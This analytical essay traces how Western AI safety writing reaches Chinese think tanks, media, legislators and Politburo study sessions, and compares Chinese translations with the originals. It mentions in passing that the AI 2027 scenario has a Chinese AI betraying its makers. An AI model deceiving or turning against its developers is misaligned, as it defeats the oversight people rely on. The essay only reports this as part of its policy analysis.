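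Xiao's own writing uses foreign sources differently. In September 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026) quoted a July blog post in which Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for immediate action on the risks of AGI as it gets closer. Xiao set this beside recent remarks by the heads of two Chinese AI companies and argued that China and the United States were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. Xiao addressed this case for talks to Western readers in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, where the article first appeared, and CISS then posted a Chinese translation.

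Chinese think tanks also get material from meetings with foreign organisations. In February 2026 CISS met in Munich with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. The agenda included the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. A month later CISS published a collection of six papers on the subject, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*. According to its introduction, the report is based on those meetings, and few Chinese documents state their foreign origins so clearly.

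### A state laboratory and an independent group

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, builds AI models and does some of China's best-known safety research. It draws more on Western technical papers than on policy papers. IAPS notes that OpenCompass, the lab's widely used testing platform, includes foreign benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model gives truthful answers.

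The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, worked at IBM in the United States for over a decade. In late 2024 the laboratory proposed an "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other is a 45-degree line. The accompanying paper sorts safety techniques into three layers, modelled on the American computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The bottom layer makes a model roughly follow human wishes, the middle one lets people intervene in what it does, and the top one has the model reflect on its own values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the Substack Logogram, finds similarities between the framework and leading Western proposals but describes it as only pointing to research areas that might help. The essay has more praise for the laboratory's tests for dangerous capabilities.

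Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation with no ministry backing, brings Chinese and foreign specialists together. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped to write the first International AI Safety Report. In February 2025 Concordia published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* with the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford institute. The "public good" idea had already appeared in July 2024 in a Chinese report whose lead drafter was Xue Lan, so it cannot simply be a Western import.

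Concordia also tests models. In its May 2026 update, listed on the home page of *AI Safety in China*, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Much of what English readers know about the other institutes comes from Concordia's newsletter. The newsletter is generally careful, but Concordia wants international cooperation on AI safety, which gives it some reason to notice encouraging signs in China.

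### A Chinese answer to the AI safety institutes

Most of these bodies came together in CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023. China attended, and several of its senior scientists began to want an equivalent. When the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically, according to Singer and colleagues.

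Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Months passed without an official announcement before CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit that Xue's institute helped host.

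Its eight founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and CCID. CICIR and Concordia AI are not among them. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising choice, since it had done little international work on AI. They suggest it may handle administration, or represent industry to balance the safety specialists.

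The association borrowed much from its foreign counterparts. Its founding document describes other countries' institutes as working on evaluation, research and standards, much as Britain first described its own institute's functions. The association also pays attention to catastrophic risks, as the early British and American institutes did, though newer ones were saying less about them by then. Its structure is less likely to have been borrowed. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, like the French and Indian institutes, but those two countries announced theirs only in January 2025, four months after Zeng's slide. A network also made it unnecessary to choose between the Chinese rivals.

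CnAISDA lacked the capacity of Britain's institute, which began with about £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, and its website appeared to exist only in English. The association does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

The English and Chinese versions of the founding document also differ. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds. The English version also opposes "the manipulation of public opinion", while the Chinese version refers only to making and spreading false information. In the name, "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. These differences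 are small, but they all bring the English text closer to what a foreign audience would expect.

There is little record of the association's work since its launch. Singer and colleagues expected the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 to be an early test of its influence. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, but the event had received high-level backing before, so his appearance is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence. The association's members have been more visible than the association. CAICT, for instance, released a 58-page report on AI safety that November.

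### Do policymakers listen to them?

Outsiders who see these institutes as a channel to policymakers point mainly to the people in them, such as Xue and Zeng, who have both served on government advisory committees on AI. Singer and colleagues also think the CnAISDA group is influencing the leadership, as suggested by a Politburo study session in April 2025 that called for systems of risk warning and emergency response. Their inference is reasonable but far from conclusive, since Chinese officials plan for emergencies in many other fields and did not need CnAISDA to suggest doing so for AI.

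The Logogram essay examines expert statements that are mostly in Chinese, many of them from speeches at events in China with no foreigners present and no English publicity. Scientists who wanted only to impress the West would be unlikely to deliver their warnings about AI this way. The essay allows that some experts may want to look like members of a farsighted global elite, but that is a different motive from deceiving foreigners.

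CnAISDA best fits the opposite view, that these are offices for talking to foreigners. It launched in Paris with an English website, and Fu Ying introduced it in an English-language newspaper. Fu wrote that it had government support, but it is unclear which part of the government provided it. Singer and colleagues have hopes for the group but think Beijing backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions. Official accounts of the main sessions at China's World Internet Conference in late 2025 barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, not yet the top leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risks there.

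The disagreement arises partly because people have different institutes in mind. CAICT clearly has a domestic role, since it can ask 17 companies for their safety procedures and set a deadline. CCID also does domestic work, for the ministry, but shows little interest in catastrophic risk. The Tsinghua institutes probably do both domestic and foreign work, because the professors who meet foreigners often also advise officials. A Western paper on AI risk is therefore more likely to reach the Chinese government through CAICT or Tsinghua than through CnAISDA itself.

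An adviser with access may still not pass on a foreign argument as its author meant it. In the article announcing CnAISDA, Fu argued against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but said that openness makes problems easier to find. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so Fu was also defending Chinese industry.

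## What Chinese media keep and cut from Western AI essays

Journalists and bloggers also change foreign arguments when they relay them, and outsiders can check the changes by comparing the Chinese article with the English original. Mainland coverage of Western essays on advanced AI is plentiful, often sympathetic and usually accurate on the technical argument. It is much less faithful to what the essays say about China, which many Chinese writers play down or leave out.

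### Sixty-one sources on four essays

The broadest survey is still the one Calvin Duff, a British diplomat, did while on sabbatical as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers four essays, all of which predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that the United States should stay ahead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. The other two are *Superintelligence Strategy* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*.

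| Essay | Chinese articles | Likely readership | State-affiliated pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | hundreds of thousands | none found |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | hundreds of thousands | one state-backed think tank discussed it |
| *AI 2027* | more than 20 | over 1 million | The Paper picked it up |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | more than 20 | over 1 million | The Paper picked it up |

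Most of the articles and posts had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views. The readership totals are rough because they count views rather than readers, and someone who follows the subject on three sites adds to all three counts.

Duff thinks the numbers rose over time because advanced AI became a bigger subject in China, perhaps partly after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. The trend is shaky, because *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, came out in March 2025, after DeepSeek's breakthrough, and got the least coverage of the four. The returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund prompted a second wave of articles on *Situational Awareness* about a year after it came out.

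The study's main percentages depend on two judgements about each source. In 85 per cent of the sources, which Duff calls neutral, the writer took no position on the essay. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and nearly always in passing. In the article, Duff gives no fuller coding rules and does not mention a second coder, so these figures are one informed reader's judgement.

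"Neutral" coverage can still use alarming language. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and compared the coming power of AI to a sword of Damocles. It also called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he campaigns to keep advanced chips out of China. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front end has already gone over a cliff.

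Sixty per cent of the sources on *AI 2027* mentioned the rivalry, compared with 18 per cent of those on *The Adolescence of Technology*, or roughly a dozen articles against four. Part of the gap may come from the essays themselves. The plot of *AI 2027* is a race between two countries, so it is hard to summarise without mentioning China, whereas Amodei covers five kinds of risk and a short summary can skip the one about dictators. But Amodei also names the party as a danger more directly than *AI 2027* does, which gives a cautious editor more reason to cut. With so few articles, it is hard to say which matters more.

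Chinese sites kept publishing this kind of material after Duff's study came out in May 2026. In August The Paper interviewed an AI ethicist about an open letter on superintelligence by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (*专访｜AI伦理学者：技术并非“降临”人间，是人类价值选择与博弈的结果*, 2026). The business site Huxiu asked in *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕？* (2026) why the people who understand AI best are the most afraid of it, and reported Amodei's call to slow the growth of AI capabilities. In November Huxiu published an interview in which Bill Gates called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Its editor told readers that the interview was abridged, which people who cut passages about China from these essays seldom do.

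### The first days of *AI 2027*

An earlier, smaller study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, shows how the cuts begin. Published on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, it focuses on what Chinese users posted between 4 and 7 April, just after the scenario came out. The researchers searched news outlets, video sites, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, then used an AI research tool to look for more. They analysed nine items: a news article, a forum thread, two videos and five blog posts.

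AI Era, a private account, published the news article on WeChat less than a day after *AI 2027* came out. The article then appeared on Sina Finance and finally on The Paper. The Paper's coverage of *AI 2027*, half of the state-media coverage in Duff's study, was therefore probably a repost, which makes it weaker evidence of official interest than an article by the outlet's own staff would be.

AI Era's article opens with a timeline of eight entries. The world's most expensive AI arrives in late 2025, programming becomes automated in early 2026, and ever stronger systems follow until December 2027, when humans have only months left to control their future. In the original, China starts taking the race seriously in mid-2026, Chinese spies steal an American model, and a Chinese AI eventually betrays its makers. None of this is in AI Era's timeline, which skips from early to late 2026. The article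 leaves out the part about China but quotes critics who find the forecast unrealistic, so AI Era was willing to include disagreement.

Other writers found ways to keep at least some of the material about China. One blogger retold the whole race using "East Big" (东大), a thinly disguised name for China. Another called *AI 2027* a science fiction article but summarised it faithfully, including the theft of the model and the passages on Taiwan. That post had only 24 views two weeks later. A Tencent News columnist dropped the rivalry but kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, and joked that it had woken up ahead of schedule.

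The Zhihu thread was the most open discussion and had by far the largest audience, with 155,480 views. Some users took the forecast seriously because Kokotajlo had been right before. Others dismissed it as half science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Many objected to how it portrayed China. One asked why former OpenAI staff would hate China when, by the user's figure, 28 per cent of the company were Chinese immigrants.

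Readers who saw the China passages often disliked them. Duff found sympathetic coverage of the essays, but most of the articles Duff collected do not mention the rivalry. The cuts may well have made readers more receptive to the essays' warnings about AI, though neither study tested this.

The LessWrong researchers found only one full Chinese translation of *AI 2027*, which had 105 views and was credited by its poster to Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Because the Zhihu thread was much more popular, they concluded that its users were reading the English original, which was accessible from the mainland without a VPN. That conclusion is convincing for the users who argued about details missing from the Chinese summaries, but many others could have joined in after reading only a summary or without reading either.

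One of the videos is weaker evidence of censorship than it looks. A Bilibili user posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of the scenario's authors, and the excerpt stops before a section called "Race with China". The researchers saw an editorial preference in this, but the uploader may just have stopped there. The excerpt is the first four sections in order, and the missing part also includes a harmless discussion of whether superintelligence could transform science.

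Several of the nine items give the report's length as 76 pages, when it is 71. Their writers were probably copying from one another, which affects how to read the percentages in both studies. If five bloggers work from one summary that leaves out China, a count shows five omissions, but only one person chose to cut it.

### One translation, compared with the original

A full translation is better evidence of what an editor considers unprintable than a summary, which has to leave things out anyway. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay, on 26 January 2026. Three days later Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a financial news service that Duff calls Wall Street News, ran a Chinese translation. Duff reports that it omitted only the paragraph singling out the party as a threat, and kept the general account of how authoritarian governments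 could misuse AI.

The cuts seem to have gone further than that. *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), an English copy of Wallstreetcn's article that appears on the investment app Longport, lacks several other passages about repression. The copy is a translation of a translation, so changes to single words may be accidents, but bad translation is less likely to explain whole missing paragraphs. Longport could also have made some of the cuts itself.

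The paragraph Duff noticed comes from a list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei ranks the actors most likely to misuse AI for power "in order of severity" and puts the party first. The entry says that China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, that it already uses AI to repress the Uyghurs, and that an AI-enabled dictatorship may be the default outcome there. It adds that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims. The copy omits this entry but keeps the words "in order of severity", so its list begins with democracies. A reader would conclude that Amodei considers democratic governments the worst danger, which is close to the opposite of what the essay argues.

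The copy also omits Amodei's description of AI surveillance, in which an AI that reads everyone's communications could list all the people who disagree with the government and find pockets of disloyalty before they grow. An attentive reader could tell that something was removed, because the next part still refers to three strategies for seizing power, though only two remain, and a later passage mentions surveillance as an item on the list.

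The other cuts mention either the party or totalitarianism. The party appears at the end of the surveillance passage, in a comparison with TikTok, and in two sentences against selling chips to China. Two more missing sentences do not mention China but warn of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" and of a totalitarian state that people cannot escape. Where Amodei writes elsewhere of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", the copy has phrases such as "centralized authoritarianism". The Chinese words for totalitarianism (极权) and centralised power (集权) sound the same, so the translator may have softened the term by changing one character, or may have typed the wrong one.

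More surprisingly, the copy still describes Taiwan as a democracy under attack and urges democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. It also keeps the suggestion that people may not be able to accept dictatorship as a form of government once powerful AI exists. An editor removing everything the party might dislike would hardly have left these passages in, so it seems more likely that someone in a hurry searched for the party's name and the word "totalitarian".

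The copy cuts the Chinese case and the two clearest statements of how bad AI-enabled lock-in could be. It keeps most of the reasoning about why a locked-in regime would last, including the familiar point that AI systems would not refuse a dictator's orders. It also keeps the argument that a country whose AI designs better AI could extend its lead until nobody could catch up. Another argument it keeps is that even if several powers stayed level, each could hold down its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because the population would have no powerful AI of its own. This implies that a regime could become very hard to remove even while strong foreign rivals exist.

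The copy also keeps part of the explanation of how AI surveillance could work, but with an American example. It includes Amodei's warning that the US government could record conversations on street corners and use AI to work out the loyalties of most citizens. It drops a clause saying that the Fourth Amendment already forbids mass surveillance at home. The omission may be accidental, but it makes the United States look worse. Huxiu's September article also mentions Google employees who object to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Chinese editors can evidently publish material on AI and repression when it concerns the American government, and officials who read it can apply it to other governments.

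Most of the changes Duff found are smaller. The account 硅星GenAI wrote about "misuse for seizing power" in general terms and did not mention the Chinese government. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The firm's version may mislead less than Wallstreetcn's, because the danger still comes from a powerful state and the order of the list does not change.

### Books

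Western books on AI risk have reached China through ordinary publishing. CITIC Press, which belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, has published mainland editions of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus*. The first of these editions was Bostrom's in 2015, and the last was Harari's in 2024. Some senior Chinese scientists know this literature well. The 2021 paper that Gao Wen co-authored, for example, drew on *Superintelligence* for its survey of possible countermeasures.

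It is not clear whether the Chinese editions are complete. Bostrom and Russell write mostly about keeping control of AI systems, so Chinese publishers have little reason to cut their books. Ord discusses how humanity could become locked into a permanent dystopia, including a totalitarian one, and Harari compares how democracies and totalitarian regimes handle information. Comparing Ord's and Harari's passages with the English would be a good first step in learning how Chinese publishers treat writing on lock-in.

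Harari's warnings also circulate outside the book. In October 2026, the technology site DoNews published *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧*, a Chinese version of an interview Harari gave to the editor of *The Economist*. Its opening summary focuses on people handing important decisions to AI for efficiency, and on trust moving from humans to algorithms. The same month, the finance site CNFOL presented Robert Wright's book on AI, titled 《造神之后》 in Chinese, as a guide for investors. A book can therefore reach Chinese readers uncut but be presented as something other than a political argument.

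### Who makes the cuts

Duff attributes most of the omissions to individual writers and editors, and the LessWrong researchers think writers censor themselves to avoid losing their accounts. The main alternative explanation is that someone in the propaganda system told them what to leave out. Readers' tastes could also explain some of the omissions, because people who follow AI news may be more interested in new models than in geopolitics.

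Readers' tastes probably explain much of why some essays get covered and others don't. Financial outlets did much of the reporting, and an essay about deterrence has less to offer their readers than Amodei's does. Wallstreetcn's introduction to his essay focuses on economic growth, lost jobs and trillion-dollar fortunes. It presents limits on chip exports as a simple and effective safety measure and omits that China is the target.

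But in the translations, at least, the cuts must come mainly from caution about the party. Taste cannot explain the Wallstreetcn version, because someone willing to read 19,000 words of Amodei would not be put off by one more paragraph, and replacing "CCP" with "large state entities" does not make the essay more interesting. The Zhihu users also had plenty to say about China when they had the chance.

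There is little sign that officials ordered specific cuts. It would be odd to remove a paragraph from a translation while leaving the original a click away, and the cuts vary too much between outlets to suggest a common order. Duff concludes that the state has no coherent line on transformative AI, which would leave room for foreign ideas. That is plausible, but the state could still influence the coverage. Writers censor themselves because they expect the authorities or the platforms to punish mistakes, and this general fear can produce many of the same omissions as an order.

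The LessWrong researchers suggested that censors had left *AI 2027* alone because few people were reading about it, and censors concentrate on material that could bring crowds together. Duff's later figures weaken this explanation somewhat, since the essays probably had over a million readers and still stayed available. The censors may consider forecasts about superintelligence unlikely to start a protest however many people read them, or they may not have thought much about the subject.

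Several comparisons would help separate these explanations. If the same article mentioned China on WeChat but not on The Paper, The Paper's editors made the cut. For *AI 2027*, the omission probably came earlier, because AI Era wrote the edited timeline itself. Comparing Wallstreetcn's Chinese page with Longport's copy would show which company removed what. A translation made outside mainland controls, such as the bilingual version of Amodei's essay that a Taiwanese blogger posted in June 2026, could show which small changes are ordinary translation errors.

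Essays that do not criticise China would make a useful control. In 2026 a NetEase account posted *AI正在创造更聪明的AI*, a Chinese-English edition of a viral American essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, with the original text above each Chinese paragraph. If mainland sites regularly print such essays whole but trim the ones that name the party, they are cutting for political reasons rather than for lack of space.

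An instruction from above would probably leave different traces, such as unrelated outlets starting to make the same cuts in the same week, or posts that named the party disappearing after months online. The LessWrong researchers also listed signs that Beijing had begun to treat AGI as a security matter: regular blocking of foreign forecasts, more uniform discussion at home, and official messages about China's own ambitions. Huxiu's articles from autumn 2026 do not suggest much uniformity. The September article argues that great-power competition has turned the experts' warnings into a reason to build AI faster, which is close to the subject that so many writers avoided in *AI 2027*.

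## How foreign ideas reach senior leaders

Most of what senior leaders know about foreign debates probably comes from documents and lectures that others prepare for them. They are unlikely to learn about Western AI writing from WeChat or Huxiu. Outsiders know something about three such routes: restricted written reports, expert lectures to the national legislature, and Politburo study sessions. The written reports probably carry the most foreign material, but almost none of the recent ones are public. Lectures are a little easier to examine, because the full text of one on AI survives.

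### Internal reports and leaders' comments

Xinhua, the state news agency, is the best-known producer of internal reference reports, or *neican* (内参). Its reporters may write one article for the public and another for officials on the same event. Ministries, party schools, universities and think tanks have their own series. Access depends on rank, and only the most senior officials receive the most sensitive bulletins.

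Foreign news has long been part of this service. Xinhua's *Reference News* (参考消息), a daily paper of translated foreign articles, was restricted for decades and went on public sale only in the 1980s. Fuller selections of foreign material stayed restricted.

Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist, explains in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) why a government that controls the press still needs such reports. People under a dictatorship hide what they think, and leaders cannot learn from censored newspapers what is going wrong, so communist governments in Europe and China built separate channels for bad news. Dimitrov writes mostly about discontent at home, but the same logic should apply to foreign criticism. Wallstreetcn had good reason to drop Amodei's paragraph about the party from a public translation, but an analyst summarising the essay for officials could keep it and might even put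 it first.

Suppose a researcher at a Beijing think tank wants officials to know about a Western paper. The researcher writes two or three pages, with the main point at the top and a recommendation at the end. If the think tank's editors approve the report, it may go to a ministry, or to the general offices that handle paperwork for the party's Central Committee and the State Council. Staff there choose from many reports, and a leader's secretaries choose again from those. Any of these people can drop or shorten the report, and few of them know much about AI. The version that reaches the leader may mention the Western paper in only one sentence, as support for a Chinese proposal.

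A leader who reads the report can circle their name on it, which shows only that they saw it. They can also write a comment, or *pishi* (批示), which may be as brief as a request that a particular minister look into the matter. In *A Unique Pattern of Policymaking in China's Authoritarian Regime* (2015), Wen-Hsuan Tsai, a political scientist in Taiwan, treats reports and comments together as a distinct way of making policy, in which the report brings a problem to the leader and the comment puts it on the bureaucracy's agenda. In *Concentrating Power to Accomplish Big Things* (2017), Tsai and Xingmiu Liao describe how leaders use comments to concentrate effort on a problem that separate departments would otherwise handle slowly or not at all. Officials who receive a comment usually have to report back on what they did.

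The most famous example of a leader's written comment on technology began with policy documents from abroad. In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, about the American Strategic Defense Initiative and Eureka, a European research programme, and argued that China had to keep up. Two days later Deng wrote on their letter that the matter needed a quick decision. Before the end of the year China had the 863 Program, which paid for research in computing, automation and other fields for about three decades. The scientists could reach Deng more easily than most people could, because they were eminent figures from China's weapons and space programmes and wrote to him directly.

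Many Chinese universities and think tanks count such a comment from a senior leader towards promotion, sometimes on a par with an article in a leading journal. This gives scholars a reason to look for foreign ideas that officials can use, and to present them as answers to problems the leadership already recognises. It is harder to interest officials in foreign warnings about problems the leadership does not recognise.

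There is no public record of a senior leader commenting on a Western essay about AI strategy or AI risk. This is only weak evidence that none has commented, because leaders' comments usually become public only when an official history or memoir mentions them or a university publicizes them.

### What Tan Tieniu told the legislature

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most of China's laws, also invites experts to lecture its members. In autumn 2018, Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture on AI. The full text is available in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Li Zhanshu, then the committee's chairman and the third-ranking leader in the party, probably heard the lecture.

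Tan used a great deal of foreign material, most of it about money and rankings. At least seven foreign companies supplied figures or forecasts: McKinsey, CB Insights, Accenture, IDC, Gartner, LinkedIn and Compass Intelligence. Tan cited McKinsey's estimate that AI would add $13 trillion to economic activity by 2030. A three-stage account of AI's development came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Tan also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but did not name him.

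A Chinese scientist told Chinese legislators in a lecture that China's AI capabilities were roughly half those of the United States, citing a 2018 report from the University of Oxford. The report was almost certainly Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which scored China at 17 and the United States at 33 on an index of AI potential. Ding wrote it to explain China to Western readers, and the scientist cited it within months of its publication. Ding's newsletter then carried the first partial English translation of the lecture.

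Tan cited one industry report within three months of its release. CAICT and Gartner released it in September 2018, and the English translation of his lecture came out on 29 November. The translators found two errors in the lecture. Tan credited the European Commission with a proposal on the legal status of robots that came from a committee of the European Parliament, and he misnamed the last of DARPA's three stages. He may have taken both from other people's summaries.

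Tan cited foreign writing on safety mainly as evidence that other countries were ahead in regulating AI. He mentioned the founding of OpenAI and the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up in California in 2017. He did not mention that the principles also call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, and he listed the belief that robots will rule the world within 30 years among the public's misconceptions. He concluded that China's AI laws were lagging and that this could hold back its industry. The case for regulation that he gave the legislators drew on Western work but left out most of the Western reasons for it.

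### "Political security" in two languages

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage, Avin and colleagues published in February 2018, bears directly on AI and authoritarian rule. Its 26 authors included Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. Tan told the legislators about it in only two sentences, saying that 14 institutions, among them Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, had warned of hidden risks to "digital, physical, and political security" and had suggested ways to reduce them.

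Brundage and colleagues used the term "political security" to cover threats to people's political life. They expected AI to make surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video cheaper and more effective. They thought these dangers were greatest in authoritarian states, but that democracies could also lose the ability to hold truthful public debates. They worried that governments might use automated surveillance to suppress dissent. In one of their invented scenarios, software that predicts civil unrest flags an office worker who has complained online and ordered materials for a protest, and a police officer turns up at his workplace.

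In Chinese official usage, "political security" (政治安全) means the security of the party's rule and of the political system, and Xi's doctrine of national security treats it as the foundation of all other security. A legislator who heard Tan's sentence would naturally have taken it as a warning that AI could endanger the party. The English report warned at least as strongly that AI could help a party like China's control its citizens. The office worker scenario, a failure of political security in the English sense, could count as a success in the Chinese sense.

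The two meanings overlap. Faked videos and foreign propaganda could threaten any government, and Brundage and colleagues discussed both. Nothing suggests that Tan set out to hide the passages on authoritarian states. He gave the digital and physical threats no more detail than the political one, and he could not cover much of a report of about 100 pages in two sentences. He may have seen only a news story about it.

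The meaning changed without anyone having to cut or mistranslate anything. Tan's sentence accurately summarizes the report's three headings. It also gives the title, so a curious legislator or assistant could have found the English original online within minutes and read what it says about authoritarian governments.

### How the Politburo's lectures come about

At study sessions, an expert lectures the Politburo directly. Hu Jintao began them soon after becoming General Secretary in 2002, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology. A session lasts about two hours, and the lecture usually takes up most of it. The members then discuss the subject and the General Secretary speaks.

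The lecture subjects follow the General Secretary's priorities. Party staff choose an expert and work with them on the lecture until it fits those priorities. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months, and lecturers may give up to three dress rehearsals. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks that party staff choose experts to say what Xi expects rather than to offer new ideas, and that the sessions mostly settle and publicise views he already holds.

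If so, a foreign idea has already been accepted by the time it appears in a lecture. It is more likely to make a difference during the months of preparation, because party staff who check a professor's draft have to learn something about the subject, and perhaps about the sources.

The sessions can have consequences. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted Xi's remarks from a 2019 session in its blockchain guidance, and a July 2023 session on military governance came a few months before the removal of nine generals. ChinaTalk's contributor treats these as signs that a session can precede action, which is fair, though many sessions have no such visible result.

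*People's Daily* lists 24 sessions of the current Politburo between October 2022 and April 2026, and only one, in April 2025, was on AI. A few others covered related subjects, including basic research in February 2023 and governing the online environment in November 2025. The rest ranged from energy security to religion and border history.

Politburo members gave the talks themselves at four of the 24 sessions. Of the lecturers at the other 20, eight were professors or university leaders and 12 came from party, state or military bodies or their research institutes, including an official from the party's discipline inspectorate and one from its personnel department. The distinction is not sharp, because Chinese universities are also part of the party-state. Qiu Yong, who lectured on education in May 2023, was party secretary of Tsinghua. But a professor is more likely than a discipline inspector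 to publish abroad and meet foreign colleagues, so the rise of inside lecturers that ChinaTalk describes probably makes speakers less likely to bring in foreign ideas.

### From Gao Wen to Yu Xiaohui

Gao Wen's session, the first on AI, took place on 31 October 2018, the same autumn as Tan's lecture and a little over a year after China published its national AI plan. ChinaTalk's contributor presumes that the session was meant to clarify how officials should carry out the plan. The leadership called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Tan also used these three words with the legislature, but they were already in the 2017 plan, so they predate both lectures.

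The second AI session, on 25 April 2025, followed the success of DeepSeek's models that winter. Party staff usually take a few months to prepare a session, so they may have started on this one in January. ChinaTalk also points out that each AI session came about two and a half years after a foreign breakthrough. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, 31 months before the first session, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 29 months before the second. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the leadership can react faster outside these sessions. An ordinary Politburo meeting in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, called for attention to general-purpose AI and its risks.

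The lecturer in 2025 was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and robotics and a former chief scientist in the 863 Program. He earned his doctorate at Keio University in Japan in the early 1980s. Studying abroad has become more of a liability in Chinese official life, so ChinaTalk's contributor finds the choice of Zheng slightly surprising and reads it as a very weak sign of openness to foreign exchange.

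On 30 January 2026, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, briefed the Politburo on "future industries", a Chinese policy term for technologies that are not yet large businesses. In the readout, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi calls for steady progress and for China to use its comparative advantages. Asia Society's weekly digest, *China 5*, attributes the emphasis on planning to waste under the previous five-year plan, including duplicated regional projects and technology that firms took to market too early.

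Yu's appearance is the most direct known link between the Politburo and people who read Western AI safety documents, since CAICT had already drawn on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. But Yu was there to talk about industry, and there is no evidence that he mentioned either framework.

Military AI came up at a session on 30 July 2026, where Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, lectured on modernising them. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports Xi's call for "decisive progress" towards that goal. In the Chinese readout, Xi also asks for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and for the gradual construction of an "intelligentised" military system. Sun was an insider, and an office like his is a likely customer for the translations of American strategy documents that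 PLA units buy.

### The argument over the April 2025 readout

Most of what outsiders know about Zheng's session comes from Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which CSET translated. It consists mostly of Xi's remarks, which are mainly about chips, software, data, education and getting industry to use AI. In the one paragraph about risk, Xi says that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asks for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

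The following week, specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about how much had changed. Helen Toner of CSET, another co-author of the report that Tan cited in 2018, was struck by how little had changed. The readout does not mention large language models, AI agents, AGI or superintelligence, and Zheng did not specialise in the fields that were then booming. She concluded that the Politburo did not seem very interested in the newer developments, or at least did not want to make them central to a public message.

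Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the readout as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, and thought its specific measures suggested that regulation would come soon. He also traced its description of AI as a public good to a statement by Chinese and Western scientists.

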